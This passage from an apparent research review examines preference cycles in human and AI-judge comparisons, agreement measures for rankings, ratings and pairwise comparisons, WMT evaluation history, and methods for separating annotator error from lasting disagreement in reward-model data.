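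The departure is small and not very robust. It was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. No individual triangle stood out either. The triangles with the largest curl involved closely related models, which fits Bakshi and colleagues' finding that voters separate near-copies more sharply than the models' scores imply. Arena also pools votes from many people and prompts, so the cyclic part isn't evidence that any visitor had a circular preference.

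Xing suggests that uneven attention could produce the pattern. Suppose A is slightly more accurate than B in a way that few people notice, and C is obviously worse written than B. People choose A over B 51% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 55% of the time. Each majority is correct and there is no cycle, but the curl is not zero. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, a Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, because B wins 64.5% of its votes on average and A wins only 53%.

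*Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) tries to explain the cyclic part by differences between individual annotators. Its model gives the population a common set of scores, then lets each annotator deviate from those scores or favour one side of the screen. It assumes that most annotators do neither. The model treats whatever remains as random noise, so it cannot represent an annotator whose own preferences are circular.

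### Cycles in AI judges

Researchers know more about cycles in language models' preferences, because models can judge every pair repeatedly. Jahan and colleagues found that GPT-4o violated transitivity at a rate of 4.7%, Llama-4 at 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 at 15.3%. Deciding each pair by an independent coin flip would make 25% of triples intransitive.

Fairly ordinary error rates could explain these figures. Suppose a judge's true order is abc and each answer has a chance ε of being wrong. A cycle appears if only the answer on a and c is wrong, or if only that answer is right, so its probability is ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε). Error rates of about 5%, 14% and 19% would match the three models' figures. The models' choices agreed with people's only 68% to 69% of the time, so errors on that scale would not be surprising.

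Cycle rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) proposes reporting both the share of triples that form a cycle and the share of documents with at least one. The second share rises quickly with the number of responses. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) analysed 3,600 profiles of AI judgments, each comparing seven systems, giving 35 triples per profile that could form a cycle. Some profiles contained a cycle, but each combined answers to five questions, so a judge could have been transitive on every question and still produced a cycle overall, as a group of voters with transitive preferences can.

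Some cycles come from the order in which the two responses are shown. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that non-transitivity correlated strongly with how much the judge's answer changed with that order. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) argues that most cycles are noise, because removing them improved response selection, model ranking and training. But these uses all need a single ranking, so removing cycles could help even if they weren't noise.

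Pokharel and colleagues had three small language models compare people waiting for housing or emergency care. The share of circular triads stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, which simple noise around one order doesn't explain well. If every case had one score and the scores were evenly spaced, adding more cases would make most pairs easy, and the share would fall roughly with the square of the number of cases. Consistency within one run also differed from repeatability. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's final rankings were the most similar from run to run.

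Some datasets contain cycles by design. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built a set of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. For example, it might compare a and b on honesty but b and c on helpfulness. A model that learns these preferences can represent cycles, but the data doesn't show that any person or AI judge has cyclic preferences.

### Several orderings inside one model

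Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's cycles come from several consistent orderings, much as a majority cycle comes from several groups of voters. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks. Two tasks had right answers (which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life) and two did not (which joke is funnier and which person a self-driving car should sacrifice).

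The researchers first tested whether one ordering with random noise could explain the choices. If so, a model that chose a over b and b over c at least half the time would choose a over c at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. For nearly every model and task, violations were much more common than sampling error would produce, and they remained when the researchers held the prompt and option order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

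The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models that allowed for random answers. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The effective number of orderings, which gives less weight to rare ones, ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B on the self-driving car task to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

Multiple orderings don't always reflect different values. On the city task, DeepSeek placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver. The highest counts of orderings may also be less reliable, since the method recovered up to four orderings well in simulations but did worse with five.

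The mixture also doesn't explain every violation. The test rejected a single noisy ordering for Gemma 4 31B on the self-driving car task, yet the fitted mixture contained only one ordering. The triangle inequality would be a more direct check, because every mixture of consistent orderings must satisfy it. A model that chose a over b, b over c and c over a 70% of the time each would violate it, so adding more orderings could not explain those choices.

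Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars. The main ordering, with 59% of the weight, prioritized sparing children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, prioritized sparing doctors, executives and people who obeyed the crossing signal. A third, with 15%, was harder to interpret. But the model assigns an ordering to each comparison separately, without linking answers from the same person. The 26% could therefore mean that about a quarter of people hold the second ordering, or that most people use it about a quarter of the time.

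## Do annotators agree more when they rank, rate or compare pairs?

In the few studies that test these formats against each other, people agree somewhat more when they compare pairs or rank items than when they rate items one at a time. No published study seems to have had the same people both rank the same AI responses and compare them in pairs. The size of any advantage also depends on how agreement is measured, and the common measures give two opposed camps the same score as people who answer at random.

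### How to measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of judgments on which two annotators give the same answer. Researchers often correct it for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kendall's tau for two rankings is the number of pairs they order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The rankings abcd and bacd differ only in the order of a and b, so their tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed rankings a tau of −1. Without ties, tau is twice the proportion of pairs ordered the same way, minus one, so the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would correspond to an average tau of about 0.45.

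Kendall's W summarises agreement among many annotators. If m annotators rank n responses, each response has a total of the ranks they gave it. S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Kendall's W is 1 if all annotators return the same ranking. If five annotators rank three responses abc and five rank them cba, the ranks for a and c each add up to 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 20, and those for b add up to 10 × 2 = 20. Because the totals are equal, W is zero. Random rankings from many annotators also produce nearly equal totals, so W is close to zero. In small panels, W for random rankings averages 1 divided by the number of annotators, or 0.2 for five people.

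Calculating tau for every pair of annotators tells the two cases apart. The table shows the results in large populations.

| Tau between two annotators | Half abc, half cba | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 1/3 | 0% | 33% |
| −1/3 | 0% | 33% |
| −1 | 50% | 17% |

The average is zero in both columns, but the opposed camps produce only the two extremes. A developer can see this difference only if the data records which answers came from the same person. The right-hand column would look the same if nobody guessed and equal numbers of annotators firmly preferred each of the six orders.

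Krippendorff's alpha works for ratings as well as rankings. It is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the answers. The ordinal version gives more weight to disagreements between ratings that are further apart. The weight is calculated by counting the answers in the dataset that lie between the two ratings, adding half of those at each end, and squaring the total. So a 6 against a 5 usually counts much less than a 6 against a 1.

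Alpha is also about zero when annotators split into two opposed camps. Suppose half of them give 7 to response a and 1 to response c, and the other half do the reverse. Two annotators rating the same response then disagree about half the time, which is as often as two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ.

### The same people, three agreement rates

Raw agreement rates from different formats aren't comparable, even when the annotators and their preferences are the same. For example, we can draw two people at random from the standard Mallows population described earlier, with abc as the central order and φ at 0.5.

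| What the two people must match on | They agree | Random answers agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, averaged over all three | 58% | 50% | 0.17 |
| The best of three | 43% | 33% | 0.14 |
| The whole ranking | 24% | 17% | 0.09 |

Even after correcting for chance, agreement figures for rankings, ratings and pairwise comparisons aren't directly comparable, because matching on a whole ranking is a stricter test than matching on one pair. The safest way to compare them is to convert every format to the same unit, usually the preferred response in each pair.

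Longer lists also contain more near-ties. If one pair in five is nearly tied, a ranking of four responses, which contains six pairs, has 1.2 near-ties on average. If the developer samples responses in the same way, the share of near-ties doesn't rise with list length, so agreement per pair needn't fall. But two people become less likely to return identical rankings as the list grows. A pairwise dataset will also show higher agreement if someone has already removed the close pairs.

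### Ratings against pairs

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared ratings with pairwise comparisons under closely matched conditions, though for paintings rather than text. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 50 paintings in their genre on five criteria, including composition and overall quality. They rated every painting from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

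| | Pairs | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Each expert's correlation with the consensus (range) | 0.777 to 0.923 | 0.714 to 0.870 |
| Average tau between two experts | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| All five experts agree, in the format's own units | 42.4% | 5.7% |
| All five agree, with ratings converted to comparisons | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total expert time | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

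The gap between 42.4% and 5.7% arises mostly because a comparison has three possible answers and a rating has five. Five people guessing at random would all agree on 1.2% of pairs but only 0.16% of paintings. Converting the ratings to comparisons removes more than half of the gap. After the conversion, kappa is 0.373 for pairs and 0.306 for ratings.

W and correlation with the consensus favour pairs partly because each expert gave many more comparisons than ratings. Zhao and colleagues turned the comparisons into a ranking by combining 612 judgments per criterion with Elo, a scoring method from chess. The rankings from ratings used only 50 scores per criterion, so one slip mattered more and many paintings tied. The converted comparisons don't depend on this averaging and still favour pairs, so the advantage is probably real, though modest.

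Comparing pairs also took much longer. One expert spent about as long comparing pairs as 15 experts would have spent rating. On average, a ranking from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings, while a ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The two figures are only roughly comparable because each format was measured against its own consensus, but a developer with a fixed budget might do better to hire more people to rate than fewer to compare pairs.

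In translation, too, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found more agreement when annotators marked errors in two translations side by side than when they marked one at a time.

### Ratings that contradict comparisons

The two formats can also produce different preferences between the same responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise comparisons for responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. They then converted the ratings to comparisons, counting equal ratings as a tie.

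| Result for 500 pairs judged by people | Share |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 17.5% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatches involve a tie in one format, which is a fairly mild contradiction. But when both formats produced a preference, the preferences were opposite about a third of the time. The 40.6% match rate is not much better than the 33% that the overall frequency of each answer would produce if the two formats were unrelated.

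Bansal and colleagues found that responses were closer in quality when their ratings disagreed with the pairwise comparison, and they suggest that people apply different criteria in each format. In one example, the annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the responses marked the denser one down heavily for its density. Different people may have done the comparing and the rating, so some of the mismatches could be ordinary disagreement between annotators.

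The choice of format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. Even if annotators agree well within each format, a developer could still be unsure which model people prefer.

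### Ranking five translations at once

The longest record of people ranking several outputs comes from WMT, an annual evaluation of machine translation. Between 2007 and 2016, its judges ranked up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed.

The 2007 evaluation comes closest to directly testing rankings against ratings. Judges ranked some sets of translations and scored others from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how much of the meaning they preserved. Agreement between judges, measured by kappa, was 0.37 for rankings, 0.25 for fluency scores and 0.23 for meaning scores. Converting the scores to comparisons raised kappa to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for meaning, so part of the gap came from the scale. Ranking was also faster, taking 20 seconds per translation compared with 26 for the two scores together.

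Later analysis made the rankings look less reliable. In 2010, kappa between judges averaged about 0.49. But *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) points out that the organisers had hidden a human translation among the machine outputs, which judges could easily agree was best. Without it, kappa fell to 0.44.

The organisers had also assumed that random judges would agree a third of the time. A judge who assigns each translation one of five ranks at random will tie two translations one time in five and prefer each of them two times in five. Two such judges agree 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 36% of the time. Using the actual frequency of ties raises chance agreement to 37%, which lowers kappa again, to 0.40. One judge twice gave different ranks to two identical translations.

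Bojar and colleagues also directly compared two systems that the rankings had not clearly separated, using 63 sentences. The systems' developers, who didn't know which output was whose, agreed on 35 (56%). After more people had judged the same sentences, the average kappa between two annotators was 0.41, about the same as for the five-way rankings. This suggests that pairs offer no great advantage over rankings, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small and the systems were unusually hard to tell apart.

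Agreement didn't improve much in later years. The table gives the averages that Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) report in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*.

| Year | Kappa between judges | Kappa for the same judge repeating a task |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 2013 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 2014 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 2015 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 2016 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

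These averages depend partly on what the judges had to rank. For translation from Czech to English, kappa fell from 0.46 in 2015 to 0.24 in 2016, when the organisers included several systems of very similar quality. Judges agreed on 51% of comparisons in 2016, against 35% expected by chance. Agreement can fall like this even when judges are just as careful as before.

### Why the organisers stopped using rankings

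In 2016, WMT tried an alternative called direct assessment. A judge saw one machine translation beside a human one and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well the machine translation conveyed the same meaning. The organisers made this the official method in 2017.

One reason for switching from ranking to direct assessment was time. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, estimated that ranking took about eight hours of work per system and direct assessment about two and a half. System scores from the two methods correlated at between 0.92 and 0.997, depending on the language pair. Judges also no longer needed to know the source language, so the organisers could hire crowdworkers for translations into English.

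Another reason was that a system's score could depend on which outputs appeared beside its own. Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017), in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*, say that rankings had unfairly penalised systems that often appeared beside good translations. The 2011 evidence for this was mixed. Systems that appeared more often beside the human translation scored lower in English to German (a correlation of −0.43), but the correlation was positive in some language pairs and only −0.11 overall. A scoring method that adjusts for each opponent's strength should also remove much of this problem without abandoning rankings.

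Low agreement between judges was a third motive, but the switch didn't show that people agree more when they rate. Kappa doesn't suit a 100-point scale, so the organisers checked whether workers gave lower scores to translations purposely damaged using a program. Only 735 of the 1,307 people who judged meaning passed. Removing the rest would probably have improved the data whichever format was used.

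The organisers then averaged the remaining scores. Bojar and colleagues describe averages of at least 15 judgments per translation as almost completely repeatable. These averages are useful for choosing between translation systems, but annotators can still disagree about a translation even when its average score is repeatable.

When the organisers still needed comparisons, they converted the scores into pairs and dropped any pair less than 25 points apart. For English to Czech, this left 32,810 of 67,404 pairs. Measuring agreement on only the remaining pairs would leave out many of the cases where people find it hard to choose.

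### Length, fatigue and order

AI responses are usually much longer than the sentences in these evaluations, so an annotator who ranks four responses of 300 words each has to remember far more. Bojar and colleagues found reasonably high agreement in the 2010 rankings only for sentences of up to ten words, although the typical sentence had 20. They recommended showing fewer translations at once or splitting long sentences. In 2007, judges who ranked short phrases instead of whole sentences had a kappa of 0.54 and took 11 seconds per item.

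Ranking saves time per comparison. In 2016, judges took an average of 5 minutes and 12 seconds to rank three sets of up to five translations, or about ten seconds per pair if every set was full. Some of those comparisons may be less reliable, since people often choose less carefully lower down a ranking.

Fatigue is harder to assess. One WMT judge worked for more than 99 hours in 2016, but that total doesn't show whether the judge's work got worse. A developer could compare agreement at the start and end of each session, as long as she shuffles the prompts so that the hard ones don't all come last. She should also record which tasks people skip. Bojar and colleagues suspected that some judges skipped sets of similar translations and accepted sets with an obviously bad one, which would make agreement look higher than it is.

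Order effects can raise or lower agreement. Suppose two annotators ignore the content and each choose the left-hand response 70% of the time. If both see the responses in the same positions, they agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If one sees them reversed, they agree only 42% of the time. Rankings can be affected in the same way when a tired annotator leaves a list of four in roughly the order it appeared in. Randomising the order separately for each person keeps shared habits like these from inflating agreement.

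This could have affected the painting study. Every expert in it chose the painting labelled A more often than B, between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. If they did so because they favoured that position, and not because A was usually the better painting, some of their unanimous answers reflect habit rather than taste.

### Better answers don't always mean more agreement

A format that helps people report their preferences accurately should raise agreement when they want the same thing, but may not when they want different things. Suppose one group prefers a to c, another prefers c to a, and everyone has the same chance of mistakenly choosing the response they like less. The table shows how often two randomly chosen people would agree.

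| Size of the two camps | 30% mistakes | 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 58% | 82% |
| 80–20 | 53% | 62% |
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |

Cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% raises agreement a lot when everyone has the same preference, but not at all when the population is evenly split. A developer who chooses the format with the highest agreement is therefore relying mainly on uncontested prompts. For contested prompts, it would be better to check whether each person gives the same answer when asked again.

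Agreement can also rise because a format changes what people pay attention to. Zhao and colleagues found that comparing pairs raised agreement most on overall quality and artistic conception, where the instructions leave the most to the experts' judgment. Comparing two paintings may have helped the experts apply their own standards more consistently. It may also have drawn their attention to the same obvious difference and away from qualities on which their tastes differ.

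## How can error be told apart from lasting disagreement?

The most direct way to separate error from lasting disagreement is to ask the same people the same question twice. Annotators who make mistakes or waver will sometimes contradict their own earlier answers, while annotators who want different things will contradict each other but tend to repeat their own answers. Saravanan and colleagues define an exact measure based on this difference.

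Repeating the question and offering a "no preference" button would together tell apart their three explanations for a 50–50 vote:

| Population | Vote | Change their answer when asked again | Choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 50–50 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

Real populations probably mix all three, so Saravanan and colleagues define three quantities for each pair of responses. A choice of a counts as 1, a choice of c as −1, and no preference as 0. Let m be the average answer one annotator would give over many fresh attempts.

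- **Average direction (μ)** is the average of m over all annotators. If people without a preference guess at random, a forced vote gives a share of (1 + μ)/2 to response a.
- **Persistent disagreement (V)** is the variance of m across annotators. It is 0 if everyone has the same m, and 1 if two equal camps always make opposite choices.
- **No strict preference (N)** is the average share of answers in which people prefer neither response.

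A forced vote measures only μ. After a 65–35 vote, μ is 0.3, but V could be anywhere from 0 to 0.91 and N anywhere from 0 to 70%.

### From repeated answers to lasting disagreement

The product of any two forced answers, each 1 or −1, is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is (1 − the average product)/2.

For two different annotators, the average product is μ², because their answers are independent. For two answers from one annotator, it is m². The average of m² over the population is μ² + V, since a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. This gives:

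- disagreement between different people = (1 − μ²)/2
- disagreement of people with themselves = (1 − μ² − V)/2

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves V/2. If different people disagree 40% of the time and people disagree with themselves 25% of the time, the gap is 15 points, so V is 0.30.

A positive V can arise without two opposed groups. Two different populations would produce the figures in this example, along with a 72–28 vote for a. In one, 82% of people prefer a, 18% prefer c, and everyone picks the response they like less 15% of the time. In the other, half the people almost always choose a, and the other half choose it 45% of the time. Only the first population has a minority that firmly prefers c. A third answer from each person would help distinguish the two, because about 12% of people would choose c all three times in the first population and 8% in the second.

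Measuring V for a single pair takes many repeats. With 100 people asked twice, a self-disagreement rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so V could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.47 even if the developer knew the disagreement rate between people exactly. Averaging over many prompts is more practical.

### Why annotators need a "no preference" option

The 25% of people who contradicted themselves may have wavered between two responses they cared about, or they may have had no preference and guessed. Repeating the question can't separate these cases. A "no preference" button directly measures how many people have no preference, but it doesn't show whether people who choose a response would choose it again, so a developer needs both the button and repeated questions.

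Forced choices distort the results more when annotators with no preference tend to guess the same way. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference and the rest are evenly divided between a longer and a shorter response. If the 40% pick the longer one four times in five, it wins 62% of the vote (0.30 + 0.40 × 0.80). Saravanan and colleagues prove that when the bias in these guesses is unknown, a forced vote no longer identifies even the direction of the average preference. Repeating the question won't expose the bias either, because people who favour length when in doubt will probably do so again.

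Ties can account for most of the mismatches between annotators. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared AI-generated research ideas, two people gave the same answer 44% of the time (95% interval 30% to 58%) but preferred opposite ideas only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one person chose a tie and the other didn't. If annotators had had to pick one idea and had resolved their ties at random, half of those cases would have been recorded as opposite preferences, raising the rate to at least 33%.

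Other annotators use such options less. *JudgeProfile* (2026) let seven raters abstain on 23 response pairs, most of them chosen because AI judges disagreed about them, but the raters still answered about 91% of the overall-preference questions. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judging how two sentences relate could choose several labels, but 83% of answers contained only one. The study concluded that much of the variation came from differences between individuals rather than uncertainty within each person. That is plausible, but an annotator who is sure of one label today might be sure of a different one next month.

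A single button for abstaining doesn't distinguish people who find two responses equally good from people who can't compare them. Saravanan and colleagues show that telling these groups apart requires separate buttons. Repeating the question with those buttons available then shows whether the same people abstain each time.

They tested all this only on simulated answers, using 360 generated questions divided equally among three remedies: averaging (V and N both low), personalising (V high) and asking a better question (N high). Each question had 512 ordinary votes and up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with an abstain option. Only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably recovered all three remedies. The simulations show that the formulas work under their assumptions, but simulated annotators don't remember their first answers or change their minds.

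### Memory and changes of mind

The formula for V assumes that a person's two answers vary independently around the same m. Memory breaks this assumption and makes people look more settled than they are. Suppose everyone chooses by tossing a coin, but 20% of people remember and repeat their first answer. People then disagree with themselves 40% of the time and with each other 50% of the time, so V is 0.20 when it should be zero.

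When annotators are asked the same question twice, it helps to leave a long delay and mix the repeats with new questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a substantial delay and reversed the order of the two responses, although its annotators were rating similarity, not preference. It also included pairs of identical responses as an attention check. In a preference study, identical pairs with a forced choice would reveal any tendency to favour one side of the screen.

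Real changes of mind lower V. If two equal camps are firm within each session but 10% of each camp switches sides between sessions, V is 0.80 instead of 1. Some of these changes are improvements. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated some images again six months later, and agreement between the two rounds was moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.54). Several scores fell because the annotator noticed a problem they had missed the first time, such as a person using a cane incorrectly.

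People can also change in the same direction. Two annotators in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) scored 250 texts a second time, and their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either person's new scores correlated with their own old ones. This suggests a shared change of view rather than random variation around fixed views, but the choice of texts could explain part of it. The researchers included texts because the annotators' first scores were far apart, and unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Choosing the repeated texts at random avoids this problem.

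A third session can help distinguish wavering from a real change of view. If people waver around a fixed view, their first and third answers will differ about as often as their first and second. If their views are gradually moving, the first and third will differ more often.

### How often do people repeat themselves?

Large repeat studies of people's preferences between AI responses are hard to find. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from only ten people and 75 comparisons, so even if every comparison were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 78%. Participants repeated 34 of the 46 preferences they had first described as "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had described as "slightly better" (58.6%). A gap this size could easily be chance in such a small sample, though it would make sense for strong preferences to last longer.

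Participants could answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. Each participant judged responses to their own past queries, some written using their personal details. Nobody else judged the same pairs, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement between people would last.

The WMT translation evaluations provide a better estimate, though for an older task. In 2016, kappa was 0.36 between judges and 0.53 when the same judge repeated a judgment. If chance agreement was the same for both, judges disagreed with themselves 73% as often as they disagreed with each other, since (1 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.73. The remaining 27% of the disagreement between judges would reflect lasting differences. The same calculation gives 12% to 32% for the years 2012 to 2015. The real shares would be lower if judges remembered some of their earlier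 answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in existing data. PRISM contains 683 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 comparisons between prompts with the same meaning.

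The team then classified 44 of the PRISM cases, all with identical text. They judged that 25 showed no real preference, like the ratings of the greeting, and that 14 showed a preference formed on the spot. One annotator, for example, rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The team inferred these labels from the content and did not ask the annotators why their ratings had changed.

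Repeatability also depends on the question. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), the Italian and German annotators were fairly consistent with themselves on overall quality (kappa of 0.72 and 0.80), but kappa was only 0.04 on whether a description lacked context. Coarser answers tend to be more stable. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), an annotator who relabelled 232 camera images three months later changed 54% of the exact labels, but 89% of the images rated for visibility both times stayed in the same broad category, good or poor.

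### Repeating a whole ranking

An exact ranking is very fine-grained, so a developer shouldn't treat any change in it as a complete change of view. A developer learns more by comparing an annotator's two rankings pair by pair, and then comparing her rankings with other people's.

The formula for V also works for strict rankings, because Kendall's tau depends only on the share of pairs that two rankings order differently. The average tau between two rankings by the same person, minus the average tau between rankings by different people, equals the average V over all pairs. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.3, the average V is 0.3. Looking at each pair separately can show that individuals waver between a and b but consistently disagree with each other about c and d.

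Repeated rankings can also show which lasting preferences go together. If half the population prefers the order abcd and half prefers badc, anyone who prefers a to b in the first session should prefer c to d in the second. Comparing across sessions is safer than looking within one ranking, where an annotator who carelessly leaves the responses in the order they appeared can produce the same pattern.

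Repeated rankings are much easier to collect from an AI judge than from people. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages five times, shuffling the responses each time. GPT-4 put the same response first all five times for only 8.4% of prompts, and the same response last for 20.2%. Requiring the same choice all five times is a strict test. A judge that picked its favourite 61% of the time on every prompt would pick it all five times for only 8.4% of prompts, while random choices would give the same winner all five times for 0.04%.

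Newer AI judges seem steadier, at least on pairs. *Distill, Debate, Discover* reports that when the order of two research ideas was reversed, GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89% of its judgments on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and Claude Opus 4.8 kept at least 80%. Claude kept only 72% to 76% on significance and clarity. Comparing two ideas is much easier than finding the best of seven responses five times, so these rates don't show how much AI judges have improved.

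### What do annotators disagree about?

Most preference datasets have no repeats, so researchers have looked for the causes of disagreement in the responses themselves. *Diverging Preferences* did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The study counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were divided.

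The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 divided pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
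| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Much of this disagreement is about style, and a preference for one style can last without reflecting any deep difference in values. "Errors" here are mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators may have missed or considered unimportant. The list has no category for annotators' misclicks or guesses, and reading the responses wouldn't reveal them.

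The study therefore identifies plausible causes of disagreement but doesn't establish them. Two responses often differ in length, so length can seem to explain a split that happened by chance. The researchers classified only pairs on which annotators disagreed, so it's unclear whether differences in length were any less common where annotators agreed.

Error could also produce many divided pairs. If everyone had the same preference but picked the wrong response 12% of the time, the four people who judged each MultiPref pair would be divided on about 40% of pairs. This comparison is rough because MultiPref has ties and excludes slight preferences. Error less easily explains the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs where some people strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

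Whatever the cause, ordinary reward models don't detect these splits. The researchers trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the average gap between its scores for the two responses. The gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a preference, 1.22 when they were divided, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in both directions, and 0.86 when they agreed that the responses were tied. Training a language model on these scores would therefore push it almost as strongly towards one side of a dispute as towards a response that annotators agreed was better.

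Replacing the single score with an average and a spread helped somewhat. The researchers showed each reward model two pairs of responses, one that annotators disagreed about and one that they didn't, and tested how often it could pick out the disputed pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and models with single scores were right 40% to 49% of the time. The model with an average and a spread was right 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual preferences about as well as the single-score models. But it learned the spread from one answer per person, so it can't tell people who waver from people who firmly disagree.

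### Should developers filter out inconsistent answers?

Developers can filter for people who answer consistently or for questions on which different people agree, and the two filters have very different effects. Suppose three populations each vote 60–40 for response a on many similar questions. The first filter keeps an answer only if the same person gives it again, and the second keeps a question only if four annotators all agree.

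| Population | People repeat their answer | Four people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps, 60% and 40% | 60–40, keeping 100% | 84–16, keeping 16% |
| Everyone chooses a 60% of the time | 69–31, keeping 52% | 84–16, keeping 16% |
| 20% always choose a, the rest guess | 67–33, keeping 60% | 84–16, keeping 16% |

Keeping only unanimous judgments makes a firm minority of 40% look like 16%, and gives the same result for all three populations. Nvidia did something similar when it left examples with high disagreement out of the original HelpSteer2 release. Keeping only the judgments that people repeat when asked again preserves the two camps, but it exaggerates weak preferences and keeps half of the guesses.

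Filtering annotators by consistency can also favour one side. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They interpret the inconsistency as a bias towards permissive ratings. But the scale may explain part of the gap, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

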